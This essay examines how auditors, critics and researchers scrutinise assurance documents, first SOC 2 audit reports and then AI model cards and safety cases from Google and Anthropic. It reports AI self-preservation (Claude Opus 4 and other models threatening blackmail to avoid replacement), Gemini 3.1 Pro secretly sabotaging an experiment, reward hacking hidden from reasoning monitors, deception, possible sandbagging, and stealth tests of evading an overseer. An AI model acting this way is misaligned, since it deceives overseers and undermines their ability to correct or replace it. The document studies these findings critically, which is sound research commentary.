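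Specialists who see many reports had noticed a wider problem before DeepDelver published. In February, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports were obviously templates. O'Brien said that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find that only the client's logo differs. The article did not name the firms, so a buyer could not have used it to identify a bad report.

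The leak gave the same people access to hundreds of reports, and clients learned from the email whom they could compare notes with. No one is known to have exposed the pattern by reading a report that a client had shared in the normal way.

### Other SOC 2 reports and the profession's response

Pawlicki says most companies hire credible auditors and most auditors use software appropriately. The AICPA has an interest in that being true, just as established audit firms have an interest in criticising cheap competitors, and neither offers a count. If every allegation against Delve is correct, it would show that an auditor could sign hundreds of nearly identical reports before anyone outside noticed, but not that most SOC 2 reports are worthless.

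Price pressure affects honest auditors too. Delve first quoted the DeepDelver author's company $15,000 for SOC 2. When the company threatened to go elsewhere, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a penetration test. Someone connected to the auditors later offered the author both audits for less than $2,000. If buyers check only that a report exists, a vendor gains little by paying for a thorough one, and the laxest auditors may attract the worst vendors, as Edelman found with trust seals.

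A competent audit can also leave false statements in place. DeepDelver says that another firm, Prescient Assurance, wrote its own tests and conclusions for Lovable, but that Lovable's description of its systems still included Delve's standard text. The description mentioned security measures that the auditor had not tested. DeepDelver assumes that Delve misled the auditor. A buyer can guard against this by checking whether each important claim in the description has a matching test.

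The AICPA already required enrolled audit firms to have another accountant review their work once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). But a reviewer who opened only one SOC 2 file could not see that the next was identical. The AICPA warned reviewers about this in May 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that reviewers who find signs of higher risk may now compare several audits, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the audits do not meet professional standards.

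Comparing five files should catch a firm that uses one template for nearly everyone. It works less well if the firm does so only for some clients. Suppose a fifth of a firm's many reports are copies and the reviewer picks five at random. The reviewer needs at least two copies to see a match, and the chance of getting them is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 26%.

Reviewers can improve on this by choosing to examine audits that a firm finished suspiciously fast, and the AICPA has told them to ask whether the timelines are reasonable.

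The AICPA has also issued ethics guidance about auditors' dealings with companies like Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) advises auditors to look closely at any contract that gives the software provider control over evidence or professional judgement. In October the AICPA proposed new criteria for the audits and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it proposed changes to how companies describe their systems (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

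Peer review does not reach firms that fail to enrol. Pawlicki says CPAs who sign fraudulent reports without enrolling, and people who pretend to be CPAs, are breaking state law, but somebody has to report them. The accountant Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that oversight has not kept pace with the market. Meanwhile, the AICPA is expanding into AI. In October, it and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

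Even when peer reviewers compare reports, each buyer still has only one. The law firm Jackson Lewis, in *The Delve Scandal* (2026), advises buyers not to treat SOC 2 as a "check-the-box" exercise. Buyers could start by asking for one document that the auditor should have seen, such as the latest penetration test. DeepDelver says this was the request its company could not meet.

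## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late model card and a published safety case

Many buyers in the Delve case never opened the security reports they had asked for. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced AI model, outsiders complained that the company had not published a safety report. They pressed Google about this for five months but said little about the test results once it published them. A separate group of researchers later spent about four person-months on a safety case for the same model.

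### Three weeks without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. It advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three voluntary promises that this omission appeared to break. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major releases that advanced the state of the art, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It accepted a similar G7 code that October. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which ask companies to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help to assess a model's risks.

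Most of the dates below come from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model without a card |
| 2 April | A spokesperson says a safety report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Gemini's head of product says there is no card because the release is experimental |
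| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page card alongside a "preview" version |
| 28 April | An updated card mentions outside testers but doesn't name them |
| 9 May | Google updates the card again; it now has 17 pages |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report, still without the testers' names |
| 29 August | About 60 parliamentarians publish an open letter, and Google replies |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed tests for dangerous capabilities among those the company had run, but gave no results from them. It reported results from more routine safety tests only as changes from an older model. For example, the rate at which the model broke Google's content rules in text had fallen by 3.6 percentage points since Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reader could not tell whether the rate had fallen from 40% to 36.4% or from 4% to 0.4%. According to Google, the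 main safety limitations were that the model refused too many requests and could sound "preachy".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported his two explanations for the missing results, that Google had released the model before it finished testing or that it had decided to withhold results until the model left the preview stage. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, also reported that the omissions made the model's risks hard to assess. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

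OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released the same month. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. But it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks, though not enough to stop its release. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to stop its release. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's first one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what companies disclose, lists Meta's account of its cyberattack tests as having minimal details and no quantitative results.

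Google justified not yet publishing a report by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and OpenAI justified publishing none by saying its model was "not a frontier model". Both companies chose these labels themselves. Employers in New York can do much the same by deciding that their hiring software falls outside the city's law.

### Results that the critics did not discuss

The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) included the missing results. Google's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels but had crossed the alert threshold for one of them, helping people carry out major cyberattacks at a tenth of the usual cost or less. Google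 promised to test models more often and to speed up its work on safeguards.

A careful reader could have asked Google several questions about this version. In April, Google had listed its dangerous-capability tests among those it ran "prior to release". In May it dropped those words and wrote that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This may have been a routine edit, but it leaves Bankston's question open, because Google may have released 2.5 based on tests of 2.0.

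The results on AI research are also puzzling. Google assessed whether the model could greatly speed up AI development. Its summary table marks this level as not reached, but the answer in the text is "Likely no", because Google had no dedicated test and relied on the model's poor scores on a set of research tasks. The text puts the model's performance on these tasks at roughly 10–30% of a human expert's, while the table gives an average score of 0.73, on a scale that appears to set a good human-written solution at 1. Google may have forgotten to update the text after recalculating the table's figure with a method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The two figures may also use different baselines. But 0.73 doesn't look like the poor performance that Google's argument relies on.

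Neither of these questions appears in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive. Its signatories, who came from Westminster and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, had three demands:

- Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models.
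- It should name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and give the dates of their tests.

The letter mentions the "minimal" card from April, but not the 17-page version or any test result. PauseAI knew about the later reports and objected that none of them named the testers. This focus is understandable, since PauseAI's volunteers had to persuade busy politicians to sign, and a missing report is much easier to explain than a benchmark score. The Future of Life Institute did examine the expanded card's cyberattack tests and recorded how many challenges each set contained, but it did so to compare companies' disclosures.

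The demand for names also mattered for checking the results. Google reported only its own tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and these included no open-ended questions about chemistry. Google said its outside testers covered chemistry, but it published neither their findings nor their names, so outsiders could ask only Google about that part of the assessment.

Google DeepMind replied on the day the letter came out. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments. The spokesperson added that its models undergo checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. In April, Google had not answered reporters who asked whether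 the institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

After persistent questions, Google named one outside tester in a statement to a magazine, five months after the release. The critics may also have hurried the fuller card along, but Google had already said in April that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The company did not start naming its testers routinely straight away. When it published the documents for its next major model, Gemini 3, Zvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, was still asking why it did not name them.

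### The argument that the model could not scheme

In the 9 May card, Google also cited a new paper containing a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals were. It did not try to prove that the model had the right goals, which would have been harder.

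In one branch of the argument, Google DeepMind claimed that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and would also need basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its setting. The company reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging it, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

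The evidence for the other branch, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, came from tests. In a stealth test, the model answers customer support tickets and can get through more of them by cheating if an overseer doesn't catch it. In a test of situational awareness, the model may have to find and turn off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email. The model solved 2 of the 5 stealth challenges and 2 of the 11 on situational awareness.

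If causing severe harm by scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one cannot do it. This argument helped Google DeepMind because the stealth results alone were not very reassuring. The model succeeded in about 45% of attempts at one stealth challenge and 35% at another, which Google described as similar to human performance. It did much worse on situational awareness, with no successes in 50 trials on 8 of the 11 challenges.

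### Four person-months of outside review

In April 2026, six researchers published a review of this safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each had worked on it about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. METR had more contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

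The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They took this approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and considered it a powerful way to counter the authors' bias towards their own conclusion. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. Two of them then each checked the logic of one branch before criticising the other's work. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, compared the safety case's claims with their cited sources, and wrote three counter-arguments.

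Their combined notes from the first reading already contained many of the doubts they later developed. Several qualified people may therefore be able to find many of the weak points in a safety case in a few days, although establishing how much each one matters takes longer.

Several of the safety case's weak points were undefined terms. It did not define "severe harm", and Google DeepMind had written in a related paper that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, based on a New York law and British government guidance: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included any tools and memory it used. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google,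 which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.

The safety case was also vague about when it would expire. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors, within about four months. But situational awareness and the planning skills that stealth requires also make a model more useful, so Google would be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe.

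The reviewers use their best-known counter-examples to challenge the analogy with employees, which rests on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, without anyone needing to be stealthy, a single bad change got past ordinary checks and reached a system where it could do enormous damage.

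Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Google DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, whereas its safety case concerns deliberate harm. This reply is only partly convincing, because a model could disguise a deliberately harmful change as an honest mistake, and the disguise would have to last only until someone approved the change. The safety case labelled its evidence on this point "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the analogy.

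They rated the tests more highly. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular challenges, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. The paper also offered no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed, which matters because the concern is about a model that deceives its developers.

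The reviewers could not assess parts of the safety case because Google DeepMind had not published a systematic analysis of hazards, a description of how staff oversaw the model or an estimate of the risk that remained after safeguards. The company listed objections to its own argument and said the argument would still hold for the near future, but did not explain why the remaining risks were acceptable. Aircraft and nuclear engineers normally produce such material alongside a safety case. It doesn't prove that anyone has done the analysis, as the Nimrod showed, but outsiders cannot check the analysis without it.

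The safety case also did not state its purpose, so it was unclear whether Google had used it to decide anything. The company cited it in the model card, but its safety framework later described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a document that supports a decision to deploy a model. If Google DeepMind meant it as research, that standard is too harsh, and some of the missing documents may never have existed.

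The reviewers nevertheless praised Google DeepMind for publishing. They found the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, commended the release of the tests for others to use, and said publication should become standard among frontier developers. They also worried that criticism might discourage companies from publishing again. Unlike the outside adviser on the Nimrod, they read the document closely and could point to the steps that failed, which they could not have done with the six-page model card. But the review appeared almost a year after the safety case, after Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, too late to affect any decision about the model it examined.

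### The training error in the Gemini 4 Argon report

Google now publishes much more about its most capable models. For Gemini 3 Pro, it issued a separate document on dangerous capabilities, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the next major model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". Two weeks later, Dragan and Popa (2026) described its safety work in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the full account in more than 90 pages, with several sections on independent outside testing. Its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model has sections on scope and key assumptions, which the reviewers had found unclear in the 2025 safety case. It is not known whether the review influenced these sections.

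Google also disclosed a mistake. Developers often train a model by rewarding good answers, and the model may learn to get the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can check it for signs of reward hacking. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered this reasoning too. The run was not part of any model Google released.

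The model mentioned shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them. According to figures from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while related terms in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them, which someone relying on its reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

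Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing the released model, because the evidence came from a training run inside Google. Cheng found the passage in section 3.4.5.2 and posted it on LessWrong within days of the report. Alongside it, Cheng presented a result from a newer outside test, in which an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, controlled what it wrote in its reasoning better than any current model. Google could not have included that result in Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety documents, because the test did not exist when the model came out.

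## The Claude Opus 4 system card and the people who check system cards

Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. Five weeks later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 124-page system card, which also covered the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Three paragraphs on page 28 made headlines. They describe a test in which the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair unless the engineer dropped plans to replace it.

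### Three paragraphs about blackmail

Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that the replacement shared its values and was more capable.

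Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but that the researchers had designed the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Anthropic did not publish the emails, the full instructions, the number of runs, figures for earlier models, or results from a version of the scenario without the threat. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the test or work out which part of the scenario led to the blackmail.

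The passage belongs to a 30-page assessment of the model's behaviour, the first that Anthropic had included in a system card. Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early version. Apollo found that this version deceived so readily that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic blamed the deception largely on the version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which Anthropic later reduced. The company disclosed that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such instructions.

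Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It inferred from its own similar tests that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. That may be right, but an auditor who finds a serious fault in a computer system would normally retest the faulty part after the repair.

Anthropic chose its safeguards based on other tests, which under its Responsible Scaling Policy cover weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to work autonomously. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it applied stricter protections, called ASL-3. It concluded that the worrying behaviour described elsewhere in the card did not amount to "a major new risk".

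### How the press and specialists read the card

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) appeared the next day. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure without explaining that the researchers had removed the other options. It also applied Apollo's finding about deception to Claude in general, although Apollo had tested only the early version. Fortune (2025) did tell readers the test was "fictional and highly contrived". According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, someone mentioned the result in Congress, but most coverage did not stress that the researchers had repeatedly tried to make the model commit blackmail.

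Some people went to the system card for more information. One reader had expected a paper or at least a thorough blog post after so much publicity, and was surprised to find only a few lines.

Specialists also raised issues that the headlines ignored. The day after the release, Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 security requirements little more than a week before announcing that it was applying them. The requirements no longer covered theft of the model by employees with any access to the systems that process its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called the change minor. The release depended on this safeguard, and finding the change required comparing two versions of the policy, which readers could not do from the system card alone.

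### Questions about the tests

In June, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* supplied most of the missing detail. The company had run a similar scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and its older GPT-4o in 15%. No model misbehaved when the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goals.

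Anthropic also explained how it had closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors held the same views. The company released its code so that others could repeat the experiments. It presented the report as "the full story" behind a detail that had received widespread attention, which suggests that press coverage influenced what it published, though the research may already have been under way.

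The following month, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by 12 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised studies of scheming more generally. It compared them with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had collected impressive anecdotes and assumed that the apes were forming sentences. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. The paper argued that AI researchers were repeating some of these errors, and that too many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and described models as if they had human motives.

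These criticisms fit the three paragraphs in the system card well, but fit Anthropic's June report less well because it included a control condition and gave outsiders the means to repeat the experiment. The June report still had the problem that the researchers had adjusted the scenario until it produced blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, told Transformer that when a model planned to email the chief executive, the team added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch argued that this was not the same as telling the model to commit blackmail, because the model could always accept being replaced. That is fair, but a rate measured in such a scenario cannot show how often a model would attempt blackmail at work.

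David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the institute's paper as evidence that such tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted more rigorous methods because they took the risks seriously. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers on the blackmail study, said that Anthropic had always been clear that the result came from a stress test. The system card does explain this, in the paragraph after the 84% figure.

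### Changes to the model

Anthropic gave agentic misalignment, its term for this kind of behaviour, a separate section in its next system card, the *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues later concluded, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), that the behaviour arose because Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, in which the model could not use tools such as email. When the model could act for itself, it fell back on patterns it had learned earlier from internet text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI.

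The researchers then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the tests lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which an AI advised a person facing a dilemma, and the model trained on these also did better on a broader assessment.

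Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios close to a test can improve its score without fixing the wider problem, which can then become harder to detect. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than several later models.

heise's *Anthropic finds answer* nevertheless reported that the problem was "now considered solved", because every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved full marks on the test. For Haiku 4.5 itself, that score is weak evidence. A reader who stopped at the news report would have had no reason to ask how Anthropic had trained it.

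Researchers kept looking for other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in new fictional scenarios. In one, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment its colleagues have decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs (95% confidence interval roughly 34% to 74%). The team published all the transcripts and warned that another model's low rate may only mean that nobody has yet found the scenario in which it fails. One member of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their criticism.

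The card therefore led to questions about the model as well as about one striking result. The press concentrated on the blackmail figure, outside scientists questioned the tests, and Anthropic did most of the research into the cause. Anthropic also corrected the card twice. In July 2025 it added a footnote and fixed some formatting. In September it replaced incorrect figures for a coding test, about four weeks after publishing the correct ones elsewhere. It did not say whether an outsider had noticed the error.

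### Scores that do not explain the conclusion

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an article on how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reported tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies use these tests to decide on safeguards. He found that the three companies published scores and stated that their models were safe enough, but usually didn't explain how the scores led to that conclusion.

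OpenAI's results on biology for its o3 model are a good example. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implies that they could not yet do so. Its evidence came from four tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting:

- On one test, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.
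- On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts.

These results seem to suggest that o3 could be dangerous. There may be a good counterargument, for instance that written questions are a poor test of whether a novice could do the laboratory work. But OpenAI did not give one, or say what score would have changed its mind.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 on cyberattacks have a similar gap. The company named two groups of challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. In the first, the model had to break into computer networks. It solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. For the second group, on three simulated networks, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on each. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done well. Anthropic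 still said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities, but it didn't make clear why.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies' tests underestimated what the models could do. Results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, such as giving it suitable tools. On a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests but had scored 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. That model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this.

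The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Users can often try several times and keep the best result, so a test that allows one attempt may be misleading. Google DeepMind changed its only test of AI research ability to count the best of several attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. This change probably explains why the model card gave two such different figures for that test.

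Comparing successive cards also showed that Anthropic had dropped a warning. It had written that Sonnet 3.7 did so well on one biology test that the test could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it said only that the new models scored below the threshold.

All this is good evidence that outsiders could not follow the companies' reasoning, but it does not prove that the reasoning was wrong. In biology, Anthropic was cautious with Opus 4, adding safeguards when it was unsure. The criticism applies more strongly to Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without those safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the companies could easily explain how they interpret their scores, but that better elicitation and real accountability would take more work.

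### Three attempts to score the reports

Stein-Perlman chose the examples and judged them alone. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied a fixed checklist to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checklist, called STREAM, lists what a company should report about its chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of the researchers assessed each item separately, and then all three settled disagreements. They also gave each company a chance to object before finalising the results.

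No single test's documentation came close to covering the checklist. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the reports combined, the companies met 16 of the 23 criteria at least once. No report gave a sample question, a full account of its elicitation or the specific results that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

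Missing details can change what a score means. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models on six tests. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three tests and may have equalled them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. On a harder version, which the test's creators later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%, an improvement that the easier version had not shown.

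*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines how fully 20 reports by developers and outside testers describe the circumstances of testing. It gives each report 0, 1 or 2 points for its coverage of each of nine subjects.

| Subject | Average out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers examined | 1.25 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| The testers' access and resources | 0.35 |
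| How the testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
| All nine subjects | 0.86 |

None of the reports stated when its findings would go out of date. The low score for selection and pay matters because a reader needs to know whether a tester had reason to please the developer. But Staufer and colleagues measured only what the reports disclosed, so a team could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed its work and explaining why.

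The third effort covers far more than safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including training data, energy use and effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

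Some of the fall came from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to meet and added companies that had not taken part before. Among companies scored in both years, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Most companies published results from many tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

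Newer work suggests progress remains uneven. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which compares what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects after release, found that companies are sharing more information privately, which governments may be able to use but journalists and independent researchers cannot. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing. A company could satisfy every item on a checklist like STREAM and still have run a poor test.

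### Hundreds of pages and a few regular readers

These studies recommend that companies disclose more, but the documents are already long, at more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and more than 90 for Gemini 4 Argon. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and their supporting pages in September 2026, about 476,000 words in total. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. At 250 words a minute, an average system card would take about two hours to read, and the whole collection would take about 32 hours.

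Even a reader with the time would struggle to compare the models, because companies run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings. Some companies also report mostly on how capable a model is, while others concentrate on safety.

There is little direct evidence of who reads the cards. Ten experts on AI testing told Staufer and colleagues in interviews that people who test models use these reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers have limited time and technical knowledge and often read only "at a high level". This observation came from two interviewees, so it is suggestive at best.

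Many others probably rely on a few enthusiasts. Campsie and colleagues say Zvi Mowshowitz's analyses of individual cards are often "book-length". These enthusiasts can find things that journalists on a deadline would miss, as Cheng did with the training error in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report. But when the enthusiasts overlook something, the people who rely on them will miss it too, and nobody has a duty to replace an enthusiast who stops.

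Shorter cards would not necessarily solve this. The Claude Opus 4 card ran to 124 pages but omitted the details needed to assess the blackmail test. Several of the omissions that Reed and colleagues identified could be fixed in little space. A sample question might need half a page, and a description of the result that would have changed the company's mind might need one sentence. Companies could start with the conclusion, the main evidence and the results that would have changed their minds, then give the full results for people who want to check them.

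### The penalty for disclosing more

Whether companies improve their system cards depends partly on what happens to companies that publish bad news. There are reasons to expect the cards to get worse. As models become more dangerous, an honest report is more likely to alarm governments and the public, which would slow the company down. Companies may also guard their methods more closely, so that more of the argument rests on evidence outsiders can't see. And they may have the cards written by AI models that are only just good enough for staff to stop checking the result carefully.

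Some pressures, however, favor closer checking of system cards. AI models could run more experiments and read more transcripts than a human team has time for. Governments and rival companies will also have more reason to check the cards as the stakes rise. People outside the companies could add to that pressure by testing each step of an argument, looking for other explanations of the results and asking the creators of a test whether a company has interpreted it correctly. If a company relies on private evidence, critics could ask it to show that evidence to a trusted outsider.

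Scrutiny of system cards could backfire if critics treat a flawed card more harshly than a missing one. A company that discloses a mistake is easier to criticize than a rival that made the same mistake and kept quiet. Critics can reduce this problem by asking competitors whether they have the same fault.

The blackmail story shows how such a penalty can arise. In May 2025 the headlines were about Claude, but Anthropic later found in experiments that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 also attempted blackmail in most runs. Google's early card contained no comparable test, and GPT-4.1 had no card. Fortune's article on the blackmail did mention the rivals' late or missing cards. The publicity doesn't seem to have discouraged Anthropic, which later published more about the problem. It may have discouraged other companies from reporting similar tests, but that would be very hard to detect.

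### Whether to tie reports to releases

Deadlines may also contribute to poor cards. Companies are usually in a hurry to release a model, which creates pressure to rush anything that must be finished first. Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, argues that requiring more disclosure at release will produce rushed work and waste safety researchers' time.

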